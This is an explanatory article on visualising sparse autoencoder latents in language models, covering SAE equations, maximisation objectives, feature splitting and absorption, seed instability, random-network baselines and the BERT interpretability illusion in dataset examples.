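# Visualising sparse autoencoder latents: finding the inputs that activate them most, and where current methods fail

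## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and what does it mean to visualise one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a vector that the larger network has computed partway through its processing, represents it with a few active units out of thousands or millions, and rebuilds the original vector from them. These units are called latents. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable pattern, such as German text, the word "quite", or talk of legalising a drug. But nobody chooses the patterns beforehand, and the trained latents have numbers rather than labels, so someone has to find out what each one responds to.

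One way to find out what pattern a latent responds to is to visualise it, which means finding inputs that make its output, called its activation, as high as possible and looking for what those inputs have in common. The term comes from research on vision models, where the result is a picture. For a language model the result is a piece of text, and *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) uses the word "dreaming" instead, because a text-only setting has no visual content. Strictly, feature visualisation means constructing such an input by optimisation, but one can also search existing text or images for it.

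### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, word pieces or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position a transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. In addition to the word's identity, the vector at the word "bank" halfway through the network may therefore hold information that earlier layers computed from the preceding text, such as that the passage is about rivers. The language models discussed here pass no information backwards from later tokens. Because all later layers draw on the residual stream, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, treat it as the natural place to study what a model represents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, also trained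 their SAEs on it, including one with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4.

Studying a network's neurons directly is difficult because many respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and those that respond to one kind of pattern monosemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that it would be very convenient if each neuron matched one clean feature of the input, so that one fired for the colour red and another for a left-facing curve. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The LessWrong essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study in which neurons of a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

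The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If the network gives each feature one of these directions, the features overlap a little, which does limited harm as long as they are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given stretch of text. The directions need not line up with individual neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features.

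Superposition doesn't fully explain why a neuron responds to several features, however. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and which each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is right whenever A occurs and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though the model has no superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded from this, and from failed attempts to train cleanly interpretable models, that it was better to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

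### How an SAE computes a latent's activation

Write x for the activation vector at one token position, with n entries, and let the SAE have M latents, where M is much larger than n. The SAE is then two equations:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

The first equation is the encoder. Its matrix W has one row for each latent. The SAE takes the dot product of that row with x, adds the latent's bias from b, and applies the activation function σ. The result f(x) is a list of M activations, nearly all of them zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each activation by that latent's column of D, then sums these columns and a constant vector c to get x̂, an approximation of x. Each latent therefore has an encoder row that determines when it fires and a decoder column that gives the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

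Three activation functions are common. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values among all the latents at that position and sets the others to zero.

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, but the SAE also needs a way to keep most latents at zero. TopK does this by construction. ReLU SAEs usually add an L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of all activations. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with this penalty. It penalises large activations as well as numerous ones, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present. Training can also reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the encoder's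 weights and enlarging the decoder's to match. The standard remedy is to fix the length of every decoder direction at one. The paper's JumpReLU SAEs instead penalise L0, the number of active latents.

Because of that loophole, the scale of an activation is partly a convention. If one input activates its latent at 40 and another input activates a different latent at 5, we learn little about which input was the better find. Top activations also tend to be much higher in late layers, as Cardoso and colleagues observed in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They therefore divide a constructed input's activation by the highest activation that the same latent reaches in a corpus. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for constructing such inputs, does the same.

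For example, if a three-dimensional input is x = (2, 1, −1), and a latent has an encoder row of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a bias of −1, its value before the activation function is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) − 1 = 1.0. Under ReLU, the latent's activation is 1.0. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.2, it is 0. Under TopK, the activation depends on the other latents. It is 0 if at least k of them have values above 1.0, and 1.0 otherwise.

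The vector x = (0.5, 0.2, 3) is longer than the first, but most of its length lies along the third coordinate, to which the encoder row gives no weight. The sum is 0.3 + 0.16 − 1 = −0.54, so the activation is 0 under both ReLU and JumpReLU. The gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to x would raise the activation fastest, is also 0, because any small change to x leaves the output at 0. This is a problem for methods that follow gradients, since a latent is inactive on nearly all text and the gradient at a random starting point will usually be 0. One fix is to work with the value before the activation function, which still has a nonzero gradient at −0.54. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*. When maximising two latents at once, they added an offset inside the ReLU so that inactive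 latents would still supply a gradient.

### The thing to maximise

Let t be an input and x(t) the activation vector that the network computes from it at a chosen layer and position. Visualising latent i means finding the input t that maximises the latent's activation, f_i(x(t)).

The t in this formula is essential because maximising over x directly has no solution. Cardoso and colleagues write their objective as a maximum over x, although their algorithm searches over prompts. In the example above, the encoder row has length one, so setting x to s times that row gives an activation of s − 1 under ReLU, which grows without limit as s increases. Capping the length of x would make the maximum finite, but there is no obvious place to set the cap, and the best x would always be the encoder row scaled to the permitted length. Anyone who has the SAE already has that row. Some SAEs have such a cap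 built in (Gao and colleagues rescale every vector to length one before encoding it), but this doesn't make the result more informative.

There may also be no text that would put the network into the state x. An investigator wants to know which texts activate the latent, and that depends on everything the network does between reading t and producing x(t). Thompson and colleagues therefore define their objective over token prompts, with an added term that rewards fluent text. A maximum exists over prompts of a fixed length because the number of prompts is finite, but there are too many to try them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. In practice, then, "the maximally activating input" always means the best input found so far. For an image model, t is a grid of pixel values within a fixed range, and the same definition applies.

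There are two main ways to find a good t. Dataset search runs the model over a large corpus and records which passages or images activate the latent most, and a single pass can do this for thousands of latents. Optimisation starts from some input and changes it step by step to increase the activation. It handles one latent at a time, but it can find inputs that no corpus contains. The steps can be arbitrarily small for images but not for text, because there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". This causes most of the difficulty in visualising the latents of language models.

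### Choices hidden in the objective

A ten-token prompt yields ten activation vectors, and so ten activations for each latent, which have to be reduced to a single score. Cardoso and colleagues use the activation at the last token. Graham and colleagues mainly use the highest activation at any token, and also tried the mean over the whole sequence. Suppose a latent's activation is 8 at one token of a prompt and 0 at the other nine, while on a second prompt it is 3 at every token. The first prompt scores higher on the maximum (8 to 3) but lower on the mean (0.8 to 3). On the last-token score, it is higher only if its one active token comes last.

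Whether the maximum or the mean is the better score depends on the latent. Graham and colleagues distinguish local latents, which fire sharply on single tokens, from global ones, such as a latent for French, whose activation can spread over a paragraph. The mean suits global latents better in principle, but in their experiments it worked worse than the maximum. The choice of score also changed which search method did better. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) swaps one token at a time, and Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) extends it by also rewarding fluency. On latents from Gemma 2 2B, counting only outputs about as predictable as human text, GCG beat EPO on 6% of latents when the score was the maximum and on 68% when it was the mean.

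Thompson and colleagues fix the prompt length at 12 tokens, Shabalin and colleagues fix it at 20, and Cardoso and colleagues aim for 10, while the passages in *ContextBench* are 10 to 100 tokens long. If the length can vary, the last-token score and the maximum have the same best value. This is because later tokens don't influence earlier ones, so cutting a prompt off right after its highest-scoring token leaves that token's activation unchanged. If the length is fixed, the last-token score is stricter, because the pattern must be completed exactly at the final position. A short limit also makes some latents hard to visualise, such as one that responds to the repetition of a long passage, which can hardly fit in ten tokens.

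One can score an input either with the encoder, as in the equations above, or by taking the dot product of x with the latent's decoder direction. Both scores are called activations, so the choice is easy to overlook. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) defines the search for top examples with the decoder direction. Shabalin and colleagues use the decoder direction for optimisation, without the SAE's bias or scaling, and warn that their values are therefore not comparable with those on Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents with their statistics and top examples.

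The two scores can rank inputs differently, because ordinary SAE training doesn't force a latent's encoder row and decoder direction to coincide, even when they start out the same, as in the SAEs of Gao and colleagues. Suppose the latent from the example has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), which is fairly close to its encoder row. The first input, with a ReLU activation of 1.0, then has a decoder score of 1.36. The second input has a higher decoder score, 1.87, even though it does not activate the latent. Shabalin and colleagues may have found such a case. One of their latents seemed to respond to repeated tokens, yet a top-scoring prompt for it contained the fragment "shenan" only once. They suspected that the search had picked a token for its direct effect on the model's output, even though the latent does not fire on it.

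### Highest, usual and downstream

Knowing which inputs activate a latent most does not tell us what it usually responds to. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens, which is about where Graham and colleagues begin to call a Gemma latent dense, fires about 5,000 times in a million tokens. The twenty strongest cases are 0.4% of those, and the rest may or may not resemble them. Thompson and colleagues warn that dreaming can mislead when the top prompts are unrepresentative. In one of their examples, a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open research model, responds almost only to phrases like "for example" when its activation is above 5, but many other kinds of prompt activate it below 5. Their search pushed its activation to about 10. SAEs are meant to produce cleaner units than neurons, but the maximum alone cannot show whether a given latent is cleaner.

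How a latent affects the model's output is a separate question from which inputs activate it. Bricken and colleagues ask for an account of when a latent fires and an account of how changing its value affects later layers, and they want the two to be consistent. They may not match, because the SAE is trained only to rebuild activations, without using downstream effects. One way to study a latent's effect on the output is to compare its decoder direction with the model's output vector for every word in the vocabulary and list the closest matches. Another is to change the latent's value and observe the result. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes increasing the value of a latent for cats, decoding the altered list of activations, putting the result back into the model and watching how its response changes. Shu and colleagues report that in recent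 studies, explanations based on outputs look more promising than those based on inputs for interpreting the text that a model generates.

The gap is widest for latents that mainly raise the probability of a particular next word. These "Say X" latents activate most strongly just before the word is due, so the inputs that activate them most don't have to contain the word. Cardoso and colleagues found enough of these latents that they showed their human raters the model's three most likely continuations beside each prompt.

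## Are sparse autoencoder latents good units to visualise?

A list of the inputs that activate a latent most strongly tells us much more about the network if the latent corresponds to something the network represents than if it is an arbitrary slice of the network's activity. The list may look equally coherent in either case.

### Better than neurons

The early case for latents was based on comparisons with neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a 512-neuron layer in a one-layer language model. One team member then scored a mixture of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Because top examples alone can mislead, the team split each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals, drew examples from all of them, and scored each interval against a single hypothesis about the unit. The median score across 412 intervals from 162 units was 12 for latents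 and 0 for neurons. The team considered a latent quite interpretable if it scored above 8, and a score of 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis.

That was a small sample with a single annotator, so the team also ran automated tests. In one of them, the language model Claude used an explanation of when a unit fires to predict which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

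Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved from this toy-sized model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They first checked whether the latents simply duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. They then had a larger Claude model explain 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and predict the activations of each on unseen text. The predictions were significantly better for latents.

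Sparsity makes any unit easier to describe, but it doesn't fully explain why latents are easier to describe than neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* by keeping only the 32 most active neurons at each token. Their main score, fuzzing, measures how often a language model that has read an explanation of a unit can tell whether the tokens highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate it. Chance is about 0.5. In Gemma 2 9B the median was 0.76 for latents and 0.62 for the sparsified neurons, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.81 and 0.55.

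These comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and neurons were an easy baseline to beat. An SAE with random weights scored 0.55 on the same test, matching the Llama neurons. Work from 2025 and 2026 has used harder tests, such as whether a second training run finds the same latents and whether an untrained network yields equally interpretable ones.

### Splitting: the size of the dictionary sets the grain

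The patterns that an SAE's latents capture depend on how many latents researchers choose before training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same layer. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. The next had three, and the largest had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues also saw it in a large model, where they found one San Francisco latent in an SAE with 1 million latents, two in one with 4 million, and eleven in one with 34 million.

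The three base64 latents show how splitting affects visualisation. One fired mainly on letters within base64 and another mainly on digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This third latent picked out base64 that encodes ordinary text. Its top examples contained stretches that decode to readable characters, and those of the other two latents did not. Recognising this from the maximal inputs required decoding them and comparing them with the other latents' inputs.

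Such comparisons are often necessary. In another of the team's dictionaries, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. A short prompt that maximises one of them will probably contain "the", and the reader must work out which other words matter. Small dictionaries have the opposite problem. Some of their latents seem to fire on every word beginning with the token "P", whereas larger dictionaries have many "P" latents that fire in different contexts and make different next words more likely. The coarse latent's visualisation is clean, but it hides distinctions that the model makes.

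Bricken and colleagues suspect that there is an ideal set of features which an unlimited dictionary would recover, and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. On this view, latents split because larger dictionaries show the same features in finer detail, and a coarse latent is a fair unit as long as nobody assumes it is the finest one. But latents both split and merge as the dictionary grows, so they don't form a simple tree. Larger dictionaries also contain new features. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger SAEs that had no counterpart in the smallest.

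For the same reason, a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in their largest SAE. A model can also express a concept through a combination of latents. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Visualising either latent alone would not reveal the combined concept.

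### Absorption: exceptions that maximal inputs cannot show

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. It can arise when a specific pattern, such as the word "short", always comes with a more general one, such as a word that starts with S.

Suppose the network's activation vector has two entries. The first is 1 if the word starts with S, and the second is 1 if the word is "short". Then "snake" gives (1, 0) and "short" gives (1, 1). The obvious dictionary has one latent for each entry, and both latents have an activation of 1 on "short".

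Another dictionary also rebuilds "snake" and "short" perfectly, but with fewer active latents. Its "short" latent has the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71), which includes some of "starts with S", and the encoder row (0, 1.41). On "short", this latent has an activation of 1.41 and rebuilds (1, 1) on its own. The "starts with S" latent keeps its decoder direction of (1, 0), but its encoder row becomes (1, −1), so its activation is 1 on "snake" and 0 on "short". The second dictionary therefore needs one active latent on "short" instead of two, and the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on either quantity is lower for the second dictionary, and under TopK this dictionary frees a place for another latent.

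The "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", but visualising the latent is unlikely to reveal this. A dataset search might return "snake", "silver" and "Saturday", and an optimiser would find similar words, so someone would naturally conclude that the latent detects words starting with S. A list of inputs that activate a latent cannot include one that doesn't. The optimiser is especially unlikely to find the exception, because the encoder row makes "short" lower the latent's pre-activation. Finding it requires running a collection of words that start with S through the model and checking where the latent's activation is zero.

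Templeton and colleagues distinguish specificity from sensitivity. A latent is specific to a concept if the concept is present whenever the latent fires, and sensitive to it if the latent fires whenever the concept is present. They measured specificity for four latents by having a Claude model grade about a thousand activating examples of each. Sensitivity was harder to measure because that requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept. As a basic check, they tested the Golden Gate Bridge latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it fired strongly on every version. A visualisation gives evidence only about specificity, so it does not show absorption, which is a failure of sensitivity.

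Real latents have gaps of this kind, whether or not absorption causes them. Bricken and colleagues found a latent whose strong activations were nearly all on Hebrew text, but its correlation with a simple test for Hebrew script was only 0.55. They suggest the correlation is low partly because another latent fires on the first byte of Hebrew characters and predicts the remaining bytes.

### A second training run finds different latents

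SAE training starts from random weights, so different random seeds give different dictionaries even when the data are the same. When comparing two dictionaries, researchers commonly count a latent as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other dictionary, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of latents were shared between runs on Llama 3 8B. Delisle and Tan found that between 44% and 68% were shared in their own experiments on ten models.

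A latent can have a good visualisation even though another SAE trained on the same model may have no matching latent. The lack of a match doesn't make the latent meaningless. Delisle and Tan cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that latents that fail to recur individually still span largely the same subspaces. Two training runs may therefore divide the same subspaces into different latents. The same work found that the stable latents, which do recur, carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, which is a reason to visualise those first.

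Delisle and Tan found that in many models, the latents that matter most to the model are less stable than others. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when a latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

They trace this to massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions. These values often depend little on what the text is about. Because of them, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lies along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct activations along such a direction equally well in many ways. For example, it can reconstruct (10, 0) with one latent that has decoder direction (1, 0) and activation 10. It can also use two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with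 activation 6.25, because their first entries then add up to 10 and their second entries cancel. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their activations are, so which combination the SAE learns depends on the random seed.

Such latents also look important because switching off one of the pair leaves the other's 3.75 in the second entry uncancelled, which can disrupt the model. An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its activation is 10, while the pair's activations sum to 12.5. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. They also removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the output, which raised the share in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

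Only about 1% of active latents are involved, but choosing latents to visualise by importance will select many of them. Their maximal inputs mostly show where the massive activations occur. In Llama 3.1 8B, these latents activate almost only on the marker that opens every text. Visualisations of them are more likely to be confusing than misleadingly clear. For the 100 most important latents in Pythia-1.4B, explanations predicted activation barely better than chance (a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). The score rose to 0.73 when the SAE was trained without the dominant direction. With the explaining and scoring models swapped, it rose less, from 0.67 to 0.74.

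Gemma 2 is largely unaffected by massive activations. Without correction, 87% of the top 50 latents recurred in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model. Cardoso and colleagues tested their search methods on Gemma 2 2B, and Graham and colleagues used the same model for half of their latents, so massive activations probably had little influence on those results.

### Clean latents in networks that have learned nothing

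Even a latent that recurs in every run may reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting networks, and scored explanations of 100 latents from each SAE with the fuzzing test. In many settings, especially in larger models, the scores were close to those for trained networks. As a control, they replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred. Scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the test does not score every latent highly.

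A network with random weights can have interpretable latents because its input is already structured. Most words are absent from most passages, so the tokens are sparse. A random network transforms their vectors randomly but can still keep them distinguishable. Suppose the network has a single layer and no activation function, and its input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and each column of D is one feature's direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions, so an SAE may be able to recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

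The latents from trained and randomised networks did differ in kind. For each latent, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of its activation across different tokens in its top examples. The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on a single token, and ln 8, about 2.1, if its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens. In trained networks, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract patterns. In randomised networks, it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

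This fits an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. They got many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature", and could not make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that SAEs capture anything beyond what a random network contains.

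So a latent for the word "nature" could have a flawless maximal input even in a random, untrained network. Constructing the input by optimisation does not solve this problem. Cardoso and colleagues count causal grounding among the advantages of optimisation, because the constructed input causes the activation, while a pattern in a corpus may be a coincidence. But the word "nature" also causes the activation in the random network, where training played no part.

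### Density, diversity and locality

A latent for one word and a latent for a style of writing are very different things to visualise. Graham and colleagues describe these differences along three axes, and Cardoso and colleagues quantified them.

Two of the axes have come up already: density, the share of tokens that activate a latent, and locality, which separates local latents from global ones. The third, diversity, is how many different tokens the latent peaks on. To calculate locality and diversity, take the latent's N top dataset examples. Write aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ for the activation at token i of example j, and let T be the collection of tokens at which the examples reach their peaks. Then:

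locality = (1/N) Σⱼ [ maxᵢ aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ / Σᵢ aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ ]

diversity = |lowercase(T)| / N

Locality is the peak activation divided by the total activation in the passage, averaged over the examples. Diversity is the number of distinct peak tokens, ignoring capitalisation, divided by the number of examples.

Suppose a latent has three top examples of four tokens each, with activations (0, 8, 0, 0), (0, 6, 2, 0) and (1, 4, 3, 2). The peak's share of the total activation is 8/8 = 1 in the first, 6/8 = 0.75 in the second and 4/10 = 0.4 in the third. Locality is the mean of these shares, about 0.72. If the peaks fall on "Little", "little" and "bit", the three examples have two distinct peak tokens after lowercasing, so diversity is 2/3.

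Both formulas use only the top examples, so they may not describe the latent's weaker activations. Diversity also counts distinct tokens rather than concepts. Graham and colleagues give a latent for numerals as an example of low diversity because it responds to one concept, but that latent could score high if its top examples peak on "3", "7" and "9", which the formula counts as three different tokens.

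For *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues divided each of three axes into low, medium and high, giving 27 buckets, and chose 205 latents by hand so that every bucket had at least two. For Gemma 2 2B, a low-density latent activates on less than 0.1% of tokens and a high-density one on more than 0.5%. The cut-offs for Llama 3.1 8B are about eight times lower because its SAE has eight times as many latents. Graham and colleagues excluded latents that activate on more than 2% of tokens or less than 0.001%.

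Diversity is low for a latent for the word "off", medium for one for pronouns, and high for one for German text. Locality also has three levels: a question-mark latent is local, one for Python class definitions is regional, and one for capitalised text is global. Among low-diversity latents, 50 are local and 16 are global, while among high-diversity latents, 12 are local and 27 are global. These uneven counts partly reflect the hand-picking, but they are also expected, because a latent for a single word is unlikely to stay active across a paragraph.

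Cardoso and colleagues used a similar grid of 27 bins to select 81 latents from each of six layers, 486 in all. They set the bin boundaries by percentile, so a "dense" latent in their sample might not count as dense under the fixed cut-offs in *ContextBench*.

These axes also affect how much we can learn from a clean visualisation. Low diversity is close to what Heap and colleagues measured as low entropy, and random networks readily produce latents of that kind. A good maximal input for a "syn" latent is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything. Cardoso and colleagues also describe a latent in Gemma's last layer that stays active throughout text about magnets and their properties. A random network is less likely to produce such a latent, so we can learn more about training by visualising latents like this one.

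### How much of a visualisation is about the model

A latent's activation depends on both the network and the SAE's encoder. A clean visualisation therefore shows that the network's activations separate these inputs from most others in a way the encoder can detect, even if no other SAE has a matching latent. This is a modest finding, because it also holds for the "nature" latent in a random network. Whether the latent covers all of San Francisco or one of eleven parts of it, and whether it includes "short", depends on the SAE's size, seed and sparsity penalty.

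Evidence that the model uses the pattern has to come from the latent's effects. SAE training ignores those effects, so Bricken and colleagues argue that if they make sense, that must be a property of the model. When they fixed latents at high values, the model generated text that matched the latents' interpretations. Templeton and colleagues used only inputs to interpret a latent as representing the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised it to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. If a latent's effects match its interpretation and a second SAE has a matching latent, a visualisation is mainly evidence about the model. Without that support, a clean maximal input for a single-token latent may reveal little more than how one SAE has sorted its training text.

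## What do the highest-activating dataset examples show, and when do they mislead?

Anyone who looks up a latent online will usually see a list of corpus passages that activate it. The passages are real text, but the pattern a reader sees in them also depends on the corpus and on which passages the list includes.

### How a dataset search works

To search a dataset, the researcher cuts a corpus into passages of fixed length and runs the language model on each one. The researcher then feeds the activation vector at every token through the SAE and records which latents activate, where and how strongly. For each latent, a program ranks the passages by their highest activation and removes duplicates, because web text contains many copies of the same notices and advertisements, and one repeated sentence could fill the top ten. It then displays the top passages with the activating tokens highlighted,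 ideally beside a sample of passages that activate the latent less strongly.

Neuronpedia gives each latent its own page. The page for one latent in an early layer of GPT-2 Small lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The latent activates on 0.008% of tokens, so if that rate holds for these prompts, it activates on roughly 250 tokens. Language models wrote the page's two labels, "references to the term 'Dream'" and "references to the company 'DreamWorks'". *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for browsing latents, reports that Neuronpedia uses 36,864 passages from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, for the Gemma latents. Neuronpedia shows samples at several activation thresholds, but GPT-4o-mini writes the labels from the top examples.

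The main advantage of dataset examples over optimisation is that people wrote them, so they are readable and resemble what the model receives in use. They also come from many documents, which makes it easier to see what they share and how they differ. Because the search records every activation, it can also show what a latent does when it is only weakly active, which optimising for the maximum does not.

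### Strong examples and typical ones

To test how much the choice of examples matters, Paulo and colleagues had a language model explain more than 500 latents using three selections of examples: only the top examples, a random sample of activating passages, and passages covering the whole range of activation strengths. They then tested the explanations on passages from every tenth of the activation range. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with the top examples, 0.76 with the random sample and 0.77 with the full range.

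These averages are close, but the choice can matter a lot for individual latents. Given the top examples of one Gemma 2 9B latent, the explainer described it as representing buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A random sample also contained "Buffy", "buffet" and the footballer Buffon, so the latent probably responds to the letters "buff". The explanation from the random sample mentioned "buffs" and "Buffy" as well as buffers. It scored 0.95 on fuzzing, while the explanation from the top examples scored 0.80.

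Another latent showed the opposite. Its top examples were about food, often leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89. Given the random sample, the explainer wrote a vague description of prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57, barely above chance. Superposition may be part of the reason, because a latent can activate weakly on text just because it contains an overlapping feature, and such passages may have nothing in common.

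The top examples may be too narrow, and weaker ones too noisy to interpret. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, explanations based on top examples were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the latent, but worse at recognising those that activate it weakly.

### The BERT illusion

Top examples can also show a clear pattern that disappears when the corpus changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. BERT places a marker before each sentence, and they used the final layer's 768-entry vector at that marker to summarise the sentence. Each entry is the output of one neuron, so they could rank sentences by any neuron.

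The first test used neuron 221 and 164,246 questions from Quora. The top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles, or perhaps that form of question. Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top ones described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940 and a band's new recording contract in August 2010. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones were about people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list suggested a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations were unrelated.

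To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia at large, bringing the total to 624,712. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which dataset the set came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
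|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top examples were real in the sense that random sentences rarely had them. But each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions also produced patterns as often as neurons did, although there was no reason to think those directions represented anything in the model.

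Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why top examples can mislead. First, each dataset covers only a small part of the language. A simple linear classifier could tell from BERT's vectors which dataset a sentence came from, so the datasets occupy different regions of the space. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together. Suppose sentences about songs and battles score 5 along a direction, while those about cookery and geography score 2. The top ten will all be about songs in a dataset of songs and cookery, and all about battles in a dataset of battles and geography. Each list is coherent because it comes from a single cluster, but the direction needn't represent either topic. Third, people see patterns too readily. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

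In the Quora data, the most unusual 1% of sentences, those furthest from the others, accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted even when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences. They also could not simply trust the dataset with the highest activations, because the activation ranges of the top ten examples from two datasets overlapped in 38% of cases.

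Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they examined. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

### Do SAE latents show the same illusion?

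The illusion should be weaker for latents. Every sentence has some value along a BERT neuron, so every dataset has a top ten, which can look convincing even if the dataset contains nothing that the neuron represents. A latent is zero on most text, so if the corpus doesn't contain its pattern, the search should find few examples or none.

The closest test on latents measured how well language models can explain them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) collected examples from the Pile, Wikipedia, the web corpus C4 and code from GitHub, using SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The number of Pythia latents that activated at all ranged from 215 on Wikipedia to 258 on the Pile. Average scores changed little across these datasets. On detection, where a language model reads an explanation and picks out the passages that activate the latent,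 the Pythia averages were all between 0.655 and 0.688.

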